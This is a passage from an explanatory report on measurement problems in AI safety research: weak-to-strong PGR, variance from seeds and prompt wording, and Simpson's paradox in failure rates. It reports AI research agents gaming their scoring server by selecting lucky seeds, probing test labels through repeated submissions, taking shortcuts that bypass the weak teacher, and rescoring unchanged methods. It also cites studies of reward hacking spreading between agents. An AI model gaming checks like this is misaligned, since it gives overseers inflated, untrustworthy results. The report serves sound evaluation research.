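PGR measures improvement from the weak supervisor's score, but the strong model usually has some ability at the task before any weak training. On chess, some of Burns and colleagues' student models did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. If such a student still beats its weak supervisor, its PGR is positive even though the training lowered its score.

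Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the scores needed to see how much the starting point matters. They trained 12 pairs of small open models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the strong model started at 75.1%, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student reached 82.5% and the ceiling was 86.3%. The pooled PGR, measured from the supervisor's score, is 3.3/7.1, or 0.46. Measured from the strong model's own starting score, the student covered 7.4 of 11.2 points, or 0.66.

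*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the score of a small ready-made chat model as the weak score. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisors on the task, so the two sets of PGRs may not be comparable. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio that compares the student with a strong model trained on a small number of correct labels. A student with a high PGR can still do worse than that model, in which case the developer would have done better to skip weak supervision and use the few correct labels directly.

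### The same PGR from different answers

Compared with its supervisor, a student gets some questions newly right and others newly wrong. Call these numbers $G$ and $L$. On a test of $n$ questions,

$$s - w = \frac{G - L}{n},$$

so PGR depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the supervisor answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the ceiling is 800. One student corrects 100 of the supervisor's mistakes and keeps all its right answers. Another corrects 250 mistakes but gets 150 questions wrong that the supervisor had right. Both score 700 and have a PGR of 0.5.

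The difference matters if the supervisor stands in for a human. People would expect a model trained on their labels to be reliable at least on the cases they can judge correctly, but the second student fails on a quarter of those cases.

Burns and colleagues measured part of this by checking how often the student agreed with its supervisor, separately for questions the supervisor got right and wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is right, so these two rates determine $G$ and $L$. With plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. The confidence reward reduced agreement mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong, as intended. These results combine the language datasets, so they don't show in which datasets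 students abandoned correct answers.

Goel and colleagues divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling model got right, but just 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right. They therefore missed more than half of the questions where only the supervisor could have taught them the right answer.

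Their averages also allow a rough estimate of how many questions students gained and lost relative to the supervisor. The supervisor, the ceiling model or both were right on 89.2% of questions, so the ceiling model alone was right on about 10%. If the 71.9% holds for the pooled questions, students corrected the supervisor on at least 7 questions in every 100. Their net gain was only 3.3 per 100, so they also got about 4 or more wrong that the supervisor had right.

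Goel and colleagues treat the 42.2% as knowledge passed on by the supervisor and conclude that the true ceiling is 89.2% rather than 86.3%. Some of the 42.2% may be luck, since a guess on a two-option question is right half the time and two training runs of the same model won't make identical mistakes. They also found that students gained more where their initial mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's, which may help explain why PGR varies between tasks. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, weakening to −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a supervisor's value depends on both how many errors it makes and which ones the student inherits.

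### A PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used PGR as the target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model the task of finding better ways to train a strong model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a weak model with 0.5 billion. Each copy could devise methods, run experiments, share findings with the others and send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

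The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The team then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the results:

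| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method was also useful on coding, where it did about twice as well as the human-tuned baseline. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics. A method's PGR on one dataset may therefore depend on an ability the model happens to have for that dataset.

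Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and retrains on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. In the production test, the score on new examples rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That gain can't be converted into a PGR without the production model's floor and ceiling. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists others with higher scores, so we can't infer from the production test how the 0.97 method would have done.

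The researchers suspect that they were mostly responsible for the failure. They had asked the model to choose between the replies with a single letter, and its preferences in that format were too weak to correct many labels. Letting it reason before choosing might have worked better. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

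### Choosing the luckiest run

The agents could ask the server for a score as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning that the agents chose their methods using the same data that was used to measure success.

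Suppose 100 runs use equally good methods, but the random seed makes their accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best run will score about 2.5 points above the mean on average. If the performance gap is 20 points, selecting that run adds about 0.125 to PGR without any improvement in the method. Seeds affect many other safety results, but here the agents searched for good ones. Some methods depend less on a single seed. One with a PGR of 0.93 combines the predictions of 16 models, but PGR doesn't account for the extra computation.

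An agent could also learn the correct label for a question by changing only that prediction and seeing whether PGR went up or down. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. On the other datasets, agents found shortcuts that bypassed the weak teacher, such as choosing the most common answer to a maths problem or running the code to see if it worked. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions meant to expose them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

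Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, and the result on mathematics suggests that the best method is a real improvement. But 0.97 is the highest of many scores on data the agents had already used, so it is probably an overestimate.

The team defends PGR because automated research needs a result that a computer can grade. Agents can't try hundreds of ideas if a human has to judge each one, and most safety problems have no automatic measure of success. Progress on weak supervision might also help people train agents for those less measurable problems. Wen and colleagues recommend giving future agents several datasets to work on and testing their ideas on new ones. Agents would still have a single target during the search, but a method that suits only one dataset would be less likely to win.

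### Safety headroom closed

The follow-up in August 2026 adopted much of this advice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each behaviour, they used three to five benchmarks and calculated the share of safety headroom closed on each:

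$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The floor is now the untrained model, so a negative value always means that training lowered the score. The ceiling is a perfect score, which has no measurement error. The team also accepted only benchmarks with a baseline between 0.05 and 0.9, so an error of one percentage point moves the ratio by at most about 0.1. These choices remove several of PGR's faults.

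They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $k$ ratios and takes the $k$-th root. If a method shows no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. An arithmetic mean would let a large gain on one benchmark offset a loss on another.

The best methods scored as follows:

| Behaviour | Model | Methods tried | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
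| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The rows are hard to compare because the models differ, and for each behaviour the team picked a model with plenty of room to improve. The combined scores can also hide large differences between benchmarks. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report that the winning method closed 68% of the headroom on giving honest feedback and 33% on judging personal conflicts. Its overall score was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third benchmark, which tests keeping to correct answers. In a separate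 run targeting ten kinds of harm at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6% overall, but its scores ranged from 9% on help with harmful activities to 54% on sexual content.

In an experiment on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the score depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom on the one benchmark the agents optimised, but scored −12% and 2% on two others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark, although their chart also shows it closing 69% of the headroom on a fourth benchmark that the agents never saw. The arithmetic mean of the four is about 33%, which is not close to any of the individual results, and the geometric score would be zero. In a larger version with jailbreaks, three teams each optimised one benchmark.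 Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero, because one rose and two fell.

The follow-up also gives more detail on variation between runs. The 82% for deception comes from one run, and Anthropic gives an average of 85% over several. For seven of the behaviours, the paper plots repeated runs with confidence intervals, although power seeking has only one run of each kind. Other comparisons rest on single runs. On sycophancy, stopping the agents from reading each other's results lowered the best score from 23% to 17%, but Chen and colleagues warn that repeating the same condition can produce a larger difference.

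Chen and colleagues say that selection biases their best scores upwards, because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a winning method. In 26 of the 39, agents rescored an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

The agents' lead over human researchers depends on which results are averaged. On deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for six human proposals. The 85% averages the best method from each run, while the 20% averages every human idea, including weak ones. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method is only 20% ahead. The humans also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

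Tests outside the optimised benchmarks support the main result. The top method beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten behaviours. The team also used Petri, a tool in which one model stages a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and then grades the worst thing the tested model did, from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the winning methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case. But a small positive headroom score did not guarantee a safer model. For deception, a model trained with one of the methods with the lowest headroom scores had a Petri score of 8.1, against 7.5 for the untrained model.

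The claim that the methods preserved general ability also depends on a pass mark. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed because the check, with 200 to 300 questions per test, could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

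## How much does a safety result depend on the random seed and the wording of the prompt?

Training the same model again with a different seed can change a safety result a great deal, although the best-measured examples come from small models outside language-model safety. Sampling the same trained model again or rewording the requests often leaves the average almost unchanged but changes which requests the model refuses. Changing the answer format or rewording the judge prompt can move the average by ten points or more.

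### Three meanings of "seed variance"

Researchers use "seed variance" for at least three kinds of variation:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Training recipe and test | How much the outcome depends on luck in training |
| The sampled output | Model and test questions | How consistently one model behaves |
| The test set | Model | How much the score depends on the choice of questions |

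A researcher who claims that a training method makes models safer needs to know how other training runs would have turned out, because the claim covers models that nobody has trained yet. This information isn't necessary for a company about to release one finished model.

An error bar can be small even when there is large variation of a kind it doesn't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how 13 training datasets affected the behaviour of eight open models, with one training run for each of the 104 combinations. The paper acknowledges that its error bars cover variation in the test data but not between training runs. Training with more seeds would have taken far more computing time.

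### Training the same model again

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the study with 43 pretraining seeds, used an artificial task. Small six-layer models learned from statements about distances, angles and other relations between 5,175 cities, without seeing their coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught the models to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups.

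Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50% across 278 pretraining seeds. The usual measurements did not show this variation. The models had almost the same error at the end of pretraining, and the median model got 89% on new questions of the kind it had trained on.

In the experiment with 43 seeds, the share of the variance that came from pretraining was 0.736. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation (ICC):

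$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation between pretrained models (3.6 percentage points), and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model (2.1 points). If we picked pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each one twice, the ICC would be the correlation between the first and second scores. It would be 0 if the pretraining seed made no difference and 1 if fine-tuning the same model again always gave the same score.

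The ICC is a proportion, so a high value doesn't mean that the variation is large. The ICC also depends on which models are in the sample. Seven pretrained models chosen to cover the full range of results gave an ICC of 0.899. Some of the seven were much more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed than others. One scored from 9% to 31% over 14 fine-tuning runs, while the worst two never reached 10%.

Miller's formula for repeated samples also applies here if pretrained models replace examples and fine-tuning runs replace samples. Ten fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model give a standard error of about 3.7 points, while a single fine-tuning run of each of three pretrained models gives 2.4. Few safety researchers can pretrain a large model even once, so most start from a published model. Repeating the fine-tuning can then only show how reliably a method works on that model.

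The same study tested Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two real but small language models that each have ten public versions differing only in the pretraining seed. After the versions were fine-tuned on questions that require combining two facts, their accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger. These results still measure reasoning rather than safety.

### Ten image classifiers

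Certified robustness is closer to a safety property, though the evidence comes from image recognition. A classifier is certified robust on an image if a program can prove that no pixel change below a given size would alter its answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and tried to certify each one on the same 100 images.

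The classifiers' accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of pixel change, the classifiers were certified on 54% of images on average, but the standard deviation was about 29 points (the paper gives both 28.8 and 28.9) and the gap between the best and worst classifiers was 83 points. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the size of the change.

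The digit result is so extreme partly because certification is pass or fail. The average certified share was 82% for pixel changes of up to 0.006, 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008. One classifier could therefore score about 30 points higher than another by tolerating changes only one seventh larger. Pass-or-fail scores for language models could exaggerate small differences between training runs in the same way.

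Le and Cao compare the spread with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to ask for confidence intervals, but it doesn't show that the gains were luck, because Le and Cao trained their classifiers in the ordinary way and the spread could be smaller for methods designed to produce robust models.

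### Misalignment after fine-tuning

There is some direct evidence about training seeds and the safety of language models. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour on unrelated topics after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. The models then completed 240 sentences three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. This table gives the drop in the average score caused by the insecure code, for the five models with a statistically significant drop on at least one seed:

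| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Someone who had used only the first seed would have reported emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models, while someone who had used only the second would have reported it in five.

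That contrast somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a small change can be enough to make a result significant or not. The drop for Llama did double, but two runs are too few to tell how unusual that is. The significance tests also treat the completions, not the training runs, as the data. A significant result therefore means only that one particular model trained on insecure code was worse than one particular model trained on secure code. Another training run might not give the same result, which is why the second seed was useful.

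### Asking the same question again

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) studied how consistently a finished model refuses harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had responses with different labels.

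Some of these label changes come from mixing temperatures. With the temperature fixed at 1, between 13% and 24% of requests changed label across the five seeds. Much of the change also comes from having a middle label, partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label with three labels, but 17.8% did when partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The changes were concentrated in requests where the right answer is debatable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable.

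Larsen warns that testers with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. On a test of this length, they would disagree about which requests were safe, but they seem unlikely to disagree about the overall refusal rate. Llama had the most label changes at temperature 1, on 23.6% of requests. Even if it refused each of these exactly half the time, the changes would mostly cancel out, and its refusal rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points.

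Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of the randomness, though in theory it should. Five attempts at temperature zero gave identical text for 73% of requests to Llama and only 18% of requests to Qwen 2.5. The text probably varied because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The label changed for between 5% and 12% of requests, in some cases because the judge gave different labels to identical responses.

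### Rewording the request

Repeating a prompt can't show how a model would respond to the same request worded differently. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each written in five ways: the standard wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The models ran at temperature zero, and a judge decided whether each response gave useful help with the request.

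| Model | Unsafe with the standard wording | Unsafe with the worst single wording | Unsafe with at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

None of the four rewordings raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate of unsafe responses, and three of them roughly halved it. Even so, 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other, because different requests failed in different wordings. A tester who compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that rewording makes the model safer.

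The figures in the last column can't fall as testers add wordings, so some increase is expected. To check whether random variation alone explained the increase, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times to two of the models. The safety label didn't change for any of the 370 requests, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses were worded differently. The models in Larsen's experiment were less stable at temperature zero, but they were smaller, and the experiment used three labels and a less consistent judge.

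Rewording also made the models refuse harmless requests. On a separate set of 250 safe prompts, models refused another wording of 6% to 18% of the prompts they had answered in the standard wording. The effect therefore looks like general inconsistency rather than a weakness specific to harmful requests. Some rewordings changed the meaning. The judge rated only 82% of the indirect questions as keeping the original intent, but leaving out the altered requests made little difference to the result.

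### Changing the answer format

Changing the format of a test can shift the average itself. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The shares of safe or correct answers were:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
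| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on open-ended ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting that such a ranking depends on the test procedure instead of choosing one order as the true one.

Some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. We therefore can't conclude from these gaps that the models behave more safely in one format.

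In a larger experiment, Gringras tested models inside programs that manage how they work on a task. One program splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the results. It usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts. With this program, the average share of non-sycophantic answers on the sycophancy questions rose by 0.4 points, which was not significant. But the average hid large changes in individual models, with the share falling by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rising by 18.8 for Llama 4.

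The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the format of the test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions with a single judge, Claude Sonnet, and the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, rewording alone moved the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

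This seems to conflict with Messing's finding that the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety score. But that figure covers only the effect a wording has on all judges alike. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the three judges differently, which would also look like an effect of wording in a study with one judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also found that changing the scoring method moved estimates of unsafe behaviour more than changing the set of prompts.

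### How many training runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the scores of two training methods vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and researchers train $k$ models with each method. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

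$$k \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With a small correction for estimating $\sigma$ from few runs, this comes to about 17 runs per method if the difference equals one standard deviation, and six if it equals two. Researchers would need about 135 models per method to detect a 10-point gain if the standard deviation were 29 points, as for the digit classifiers. If it were 6 points, which is typical of the Mars task, seven would be enough.

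More test questions or repeated samples can't replace training runs, but they help in comparing two finished models. In Wang's example with 164 programming questions, testers who ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions can only detect differences of at least about 11 points. Comparing the models question by question reduces this minimum to 8 points, and also averaging over many samples reduces it to between 2 and 4.

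Many papers report three training runs, which is much better than one but still gives a poor estimate of the spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs will be less than half the true value 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

Three runs are even less informative when a few runs behave very differently from the rest. In the city experiment, only 15 of 278 pretrained models scored 30% or more on the mixed questions, and three runs picked at random would include none of these better models 85% of the time. Similarly, if one safety-training run in 20 produced a dangerous model, a sample of three would contain no dangerous model about as often.

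Reporting only the best run inflates a result, even when there are few runs to choose from. The best of three runs that differ only by chance scores on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. A researcher who compares the best of ten runs of a new method with one run of an old method will usually find an improvement even if the two methods are equally good. The bias could be very large for the ten digit classifiers, because the 83-point gap means that the best was certified on at least 83 of the 100 images and the worst on at most 17.

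Anthropic's automated researchers searched for random seeds that happened to score well, and companies can similarly test several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publish only the best score. Messing estimates that averaging over a better choice of prompts and judges would reduce the scope for gains from this kind of selection by about 43%.

There is a reasonable case for choosing the best run to deploy, since a certificate applies to a particular model, not the method that produced it. Le and Cao reject this, partly because a lucky seed may not do as well on new images. A developer can address much of that objection by choosing the model on one set of inputs and testing it on another. The score would then fairly describe that model, but not a typical run.

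### How many samples and wordings?

The number of samples needed per request depends on the temperature. For each request to Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label from one sample with the majority label from five. The two labels matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and at least five at higher ones. But a majority label is a lenient standard for safety, because a model that complies with a request in two of five attempts still counts as refusing it.

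For wordings, it matters whether testers want the average or the list of requests that fail. If they use $V$ wordings of each of $N$ requests, wording adds

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{request}\times\text{wording}}^2}{NV}$$

to the variance of the average. The first term comes from wordings that make every request more or less likely to succeed, and only more wordings can reduce it. The second comes from particular combinations of request and wording, and it also shrinks as testers add requests. In Zhou and colleagues' results, most of the variation seems to be of the second kind, so one wording of several hundred requests can give a fairly good average.

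Testing each request in only one wording misses many of the unsafe ones. Of the requests that were unsafe in at least one of five wordings, a single wording revealed 53% on average, two revealed 73% and three revealed 85%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using about three. All five together reveal 100% by definition, so these figures don't account for requests that would fail only in a sixth wording.

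Messing's calculations suggest that using several judges and several wordings of their instructions is better than repeating the same measurement. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduce the error by only another 5%. Since the best mix of wordings, judges and repeats differs between tests, Messing recommends a small pilot study to find where most of the variance comes from.

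## When do subgroups contradict the overall score?

A test's overall failure rate is a weighted average of the failure rates in its subgroups, such as languages or types of harm. If two models are tested on different mixes of requests, one can do better in every subgroup and still do worse overall, which is known as Simpson's paradox. This can't happen when both models answer the same requests and the requests are weighted the same way, but even then a good overall score can hide a very high failure rate in one subgroup.

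### Better in both languages, worse overall

Suppose two chatbots have each handled 1,000 harmful requests, some in English and some in a rarer language. The table counts the requests that each model complied with:

| | English | Rarer language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| Model B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |

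Model B fails less often than Model A in both languages, but its overall failure rate is almost four times as high. Both models do much worse in the rarer language, which makes up 90% of B's requests but only 10% of A's.

Simpson's paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and George Yule had pointed it out around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's numbers for a medical treatment. Among all 52 patients, the success rate was 50% with or without the treatment. But both men and women did better with the treatment than without it (about 61% against 57% for men, and 44% against 40% for women). Women were less likely to recover, and they made up most of the treated patients but a minority of the untreated.

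In Simpson's numbers, the difference disappears but does not reverse. It fully reversed in data from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Italy had a lower fatality rate than China in every age group but a higher one overall, because Italy's patients were older on average.

### Why a reversal needs unequal mixes

Write $a_g$ and $b_g$ for the two models' failure rates in subgroup $g$, and $u_g$ and $v_g$ for the shares of their requests that fall in it. The overall rates are

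$$\bar a = \sum_g u_g\, a_g, \qquad \bar b = \sum_g v_g\, b_g.$$

If both models face the same mix, with shares $w_g$, the difference becomes

$$\bar b - \bar a = \sum_g w_g\,(b_g - a_g).$$

When both models get the same mix of requests, the difference between their overall scores is a weighted average of the subgroup differences, so a model that is better in every subgroup must also be better overall. With A's mix, B would fail on 2.9% of requests, compared with 4.8% for A. With B's mix, B fails on 18.1%, compared with the 27.2% that A would fail on.

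When the mixes differ, the overall gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar b - \bar a = \sum_g \frac{u_g + v_g}{2}\,(b_g - a_g) + \sum_g (v_g - u_g)\,\frac{a_g + b_g}{2}.$$

The first part comes from the models' failure rates and the second from the mix. In the example, the failure rates contribute −5.5 percentage points, which favours B, and the mix contributes +18.8, for the observed gap of 13.3 points.

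A reversal requires the two models' ranges of subgroup rates to overlap, as well as unequal mixes, because a model's overall rate always lies between its lowest and highest subgroup rates. If B failed on 1% of English requests and 1.5% of the others, its overall rate would stay below A's lowest subgroup rate of 2%, whatever the mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which random data produced a reversal at most about 3% of the time. That frequency may differ for real data, partly because researchers can divide it into subgroups in many ways.

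Equal mixes give less protection when a statistical model reports odds ratios instead of differences in rates. Suppose a jailbreak, a trick for getting around safety training, raises the failure rate from 20% to 50% on half of the requests and from 50% to 80% on the other half. The odds of failure are multiplied by 4 in each half. Overall, the failure rate rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.4. The overall odds ratio still shows the right direction, but it is smaller than the ratio in either half.

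### Where unequal mixes come from

In deployment logs, the conversations each model receives depend on who uses it and for what. A cheap model may attract users from different countries than an expensive one, and a company may send difficult conversations to its most capable model. The raw failure rates then reflect these differences as well as how each model behaved.

Red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards, can produce even more uneven mixes of requests, because attackers repeat whatever works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes results from its open red-teaming competitions. In the November competition, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in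 safeguards. But if participants found one weak spot in a model and kept returning to it, that model could rank below another whose safeguards are weaker on every type of request.

Testers can also create unequal mixes by filtering responses. They may give two models the same requests, then discard responses that are in the wrong format or that the judge couldn't label. If one model's discarded responses were mainly to difficult requests, its score covers an easier mix of requests than the other model's.

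AI agents can change the mix of subgroups through their own behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At these rates, the overall cheating rate would be about 6% if one agent in ten had a cheating neighbour and about 40% if nine in ten did, even though the rate within each group would stay the same.

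### When to trust the subgroup figures

The language a person speaks can affect both which model they use and how likely that model is to fail. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. The usual remedy is to compare the models within each subgroup, then calculate each model's overall failure rate using the same mix of subgroups. Half of all requests in the example were in English. With that mix, A would fail on 16% of requests and B on 10.5%, so B is the safer model.

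The same numbers could describe short conversations instead of English and long ones instead of the rarer language. Suppose the company assigns users to models at random, and B tends to draw people into long conversations, where both models' safeguards weaken. B still fails less often at each length, but moving users from A to B would raise the overall failure rate from 4.8% to 18.1%, because B makes conversations longer. The pooled figure is the right one here, and comparing conversations of equal length would hide most of the harm.

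The same table therefore supports opposite conclusions, and only knowledge of what causes what can settle which is correct. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* recommends a test that Judea Pearl published in 1993, the back-door criterion. It allows researchers to adjust for a set of variables if two conditions hold:

1. The choice of model doesn't affect any of the variables.
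2. The variables block every path that connects the choice of model to failure through something that influenced that choice.

Native language meets the first condition, since using a different chatbot doesn't change it, but conversation length does not. The second condition is harder to check in real logs. If speakers of the rarer language are more likely to be on a free plan, and free users send riskier requests, adjusting for language alone may not be enough.

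The first condition also rules out variables that depend on both the model and the failure, such as whether a user reported the conversation. Suppose two models fail equally often, but users often report one of them for being rude. A smaller share of that model's reported conversations will contain safety failures, so it will look safer than the other model in this subgroup.

The right figure also depends on the decision. A speaker of the rarer language needs the rate for that language. A company entering a market where 70% of requests will be in that language should weight the rates by that mix, which gives 21.6% for A and 14.3% for B. The pooled rate from the original logs is useful for counting past failures, but it would be a poor forecast for the new market.

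### Correlations that exist only between tasks

A related problem affects correlations. Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a model's internal activations and flags lies. They test it on equal numbers of responses from two tasks:

| Task | Responses that are lies | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80% | 80% |
| Factual quiz | 20% | 20% |

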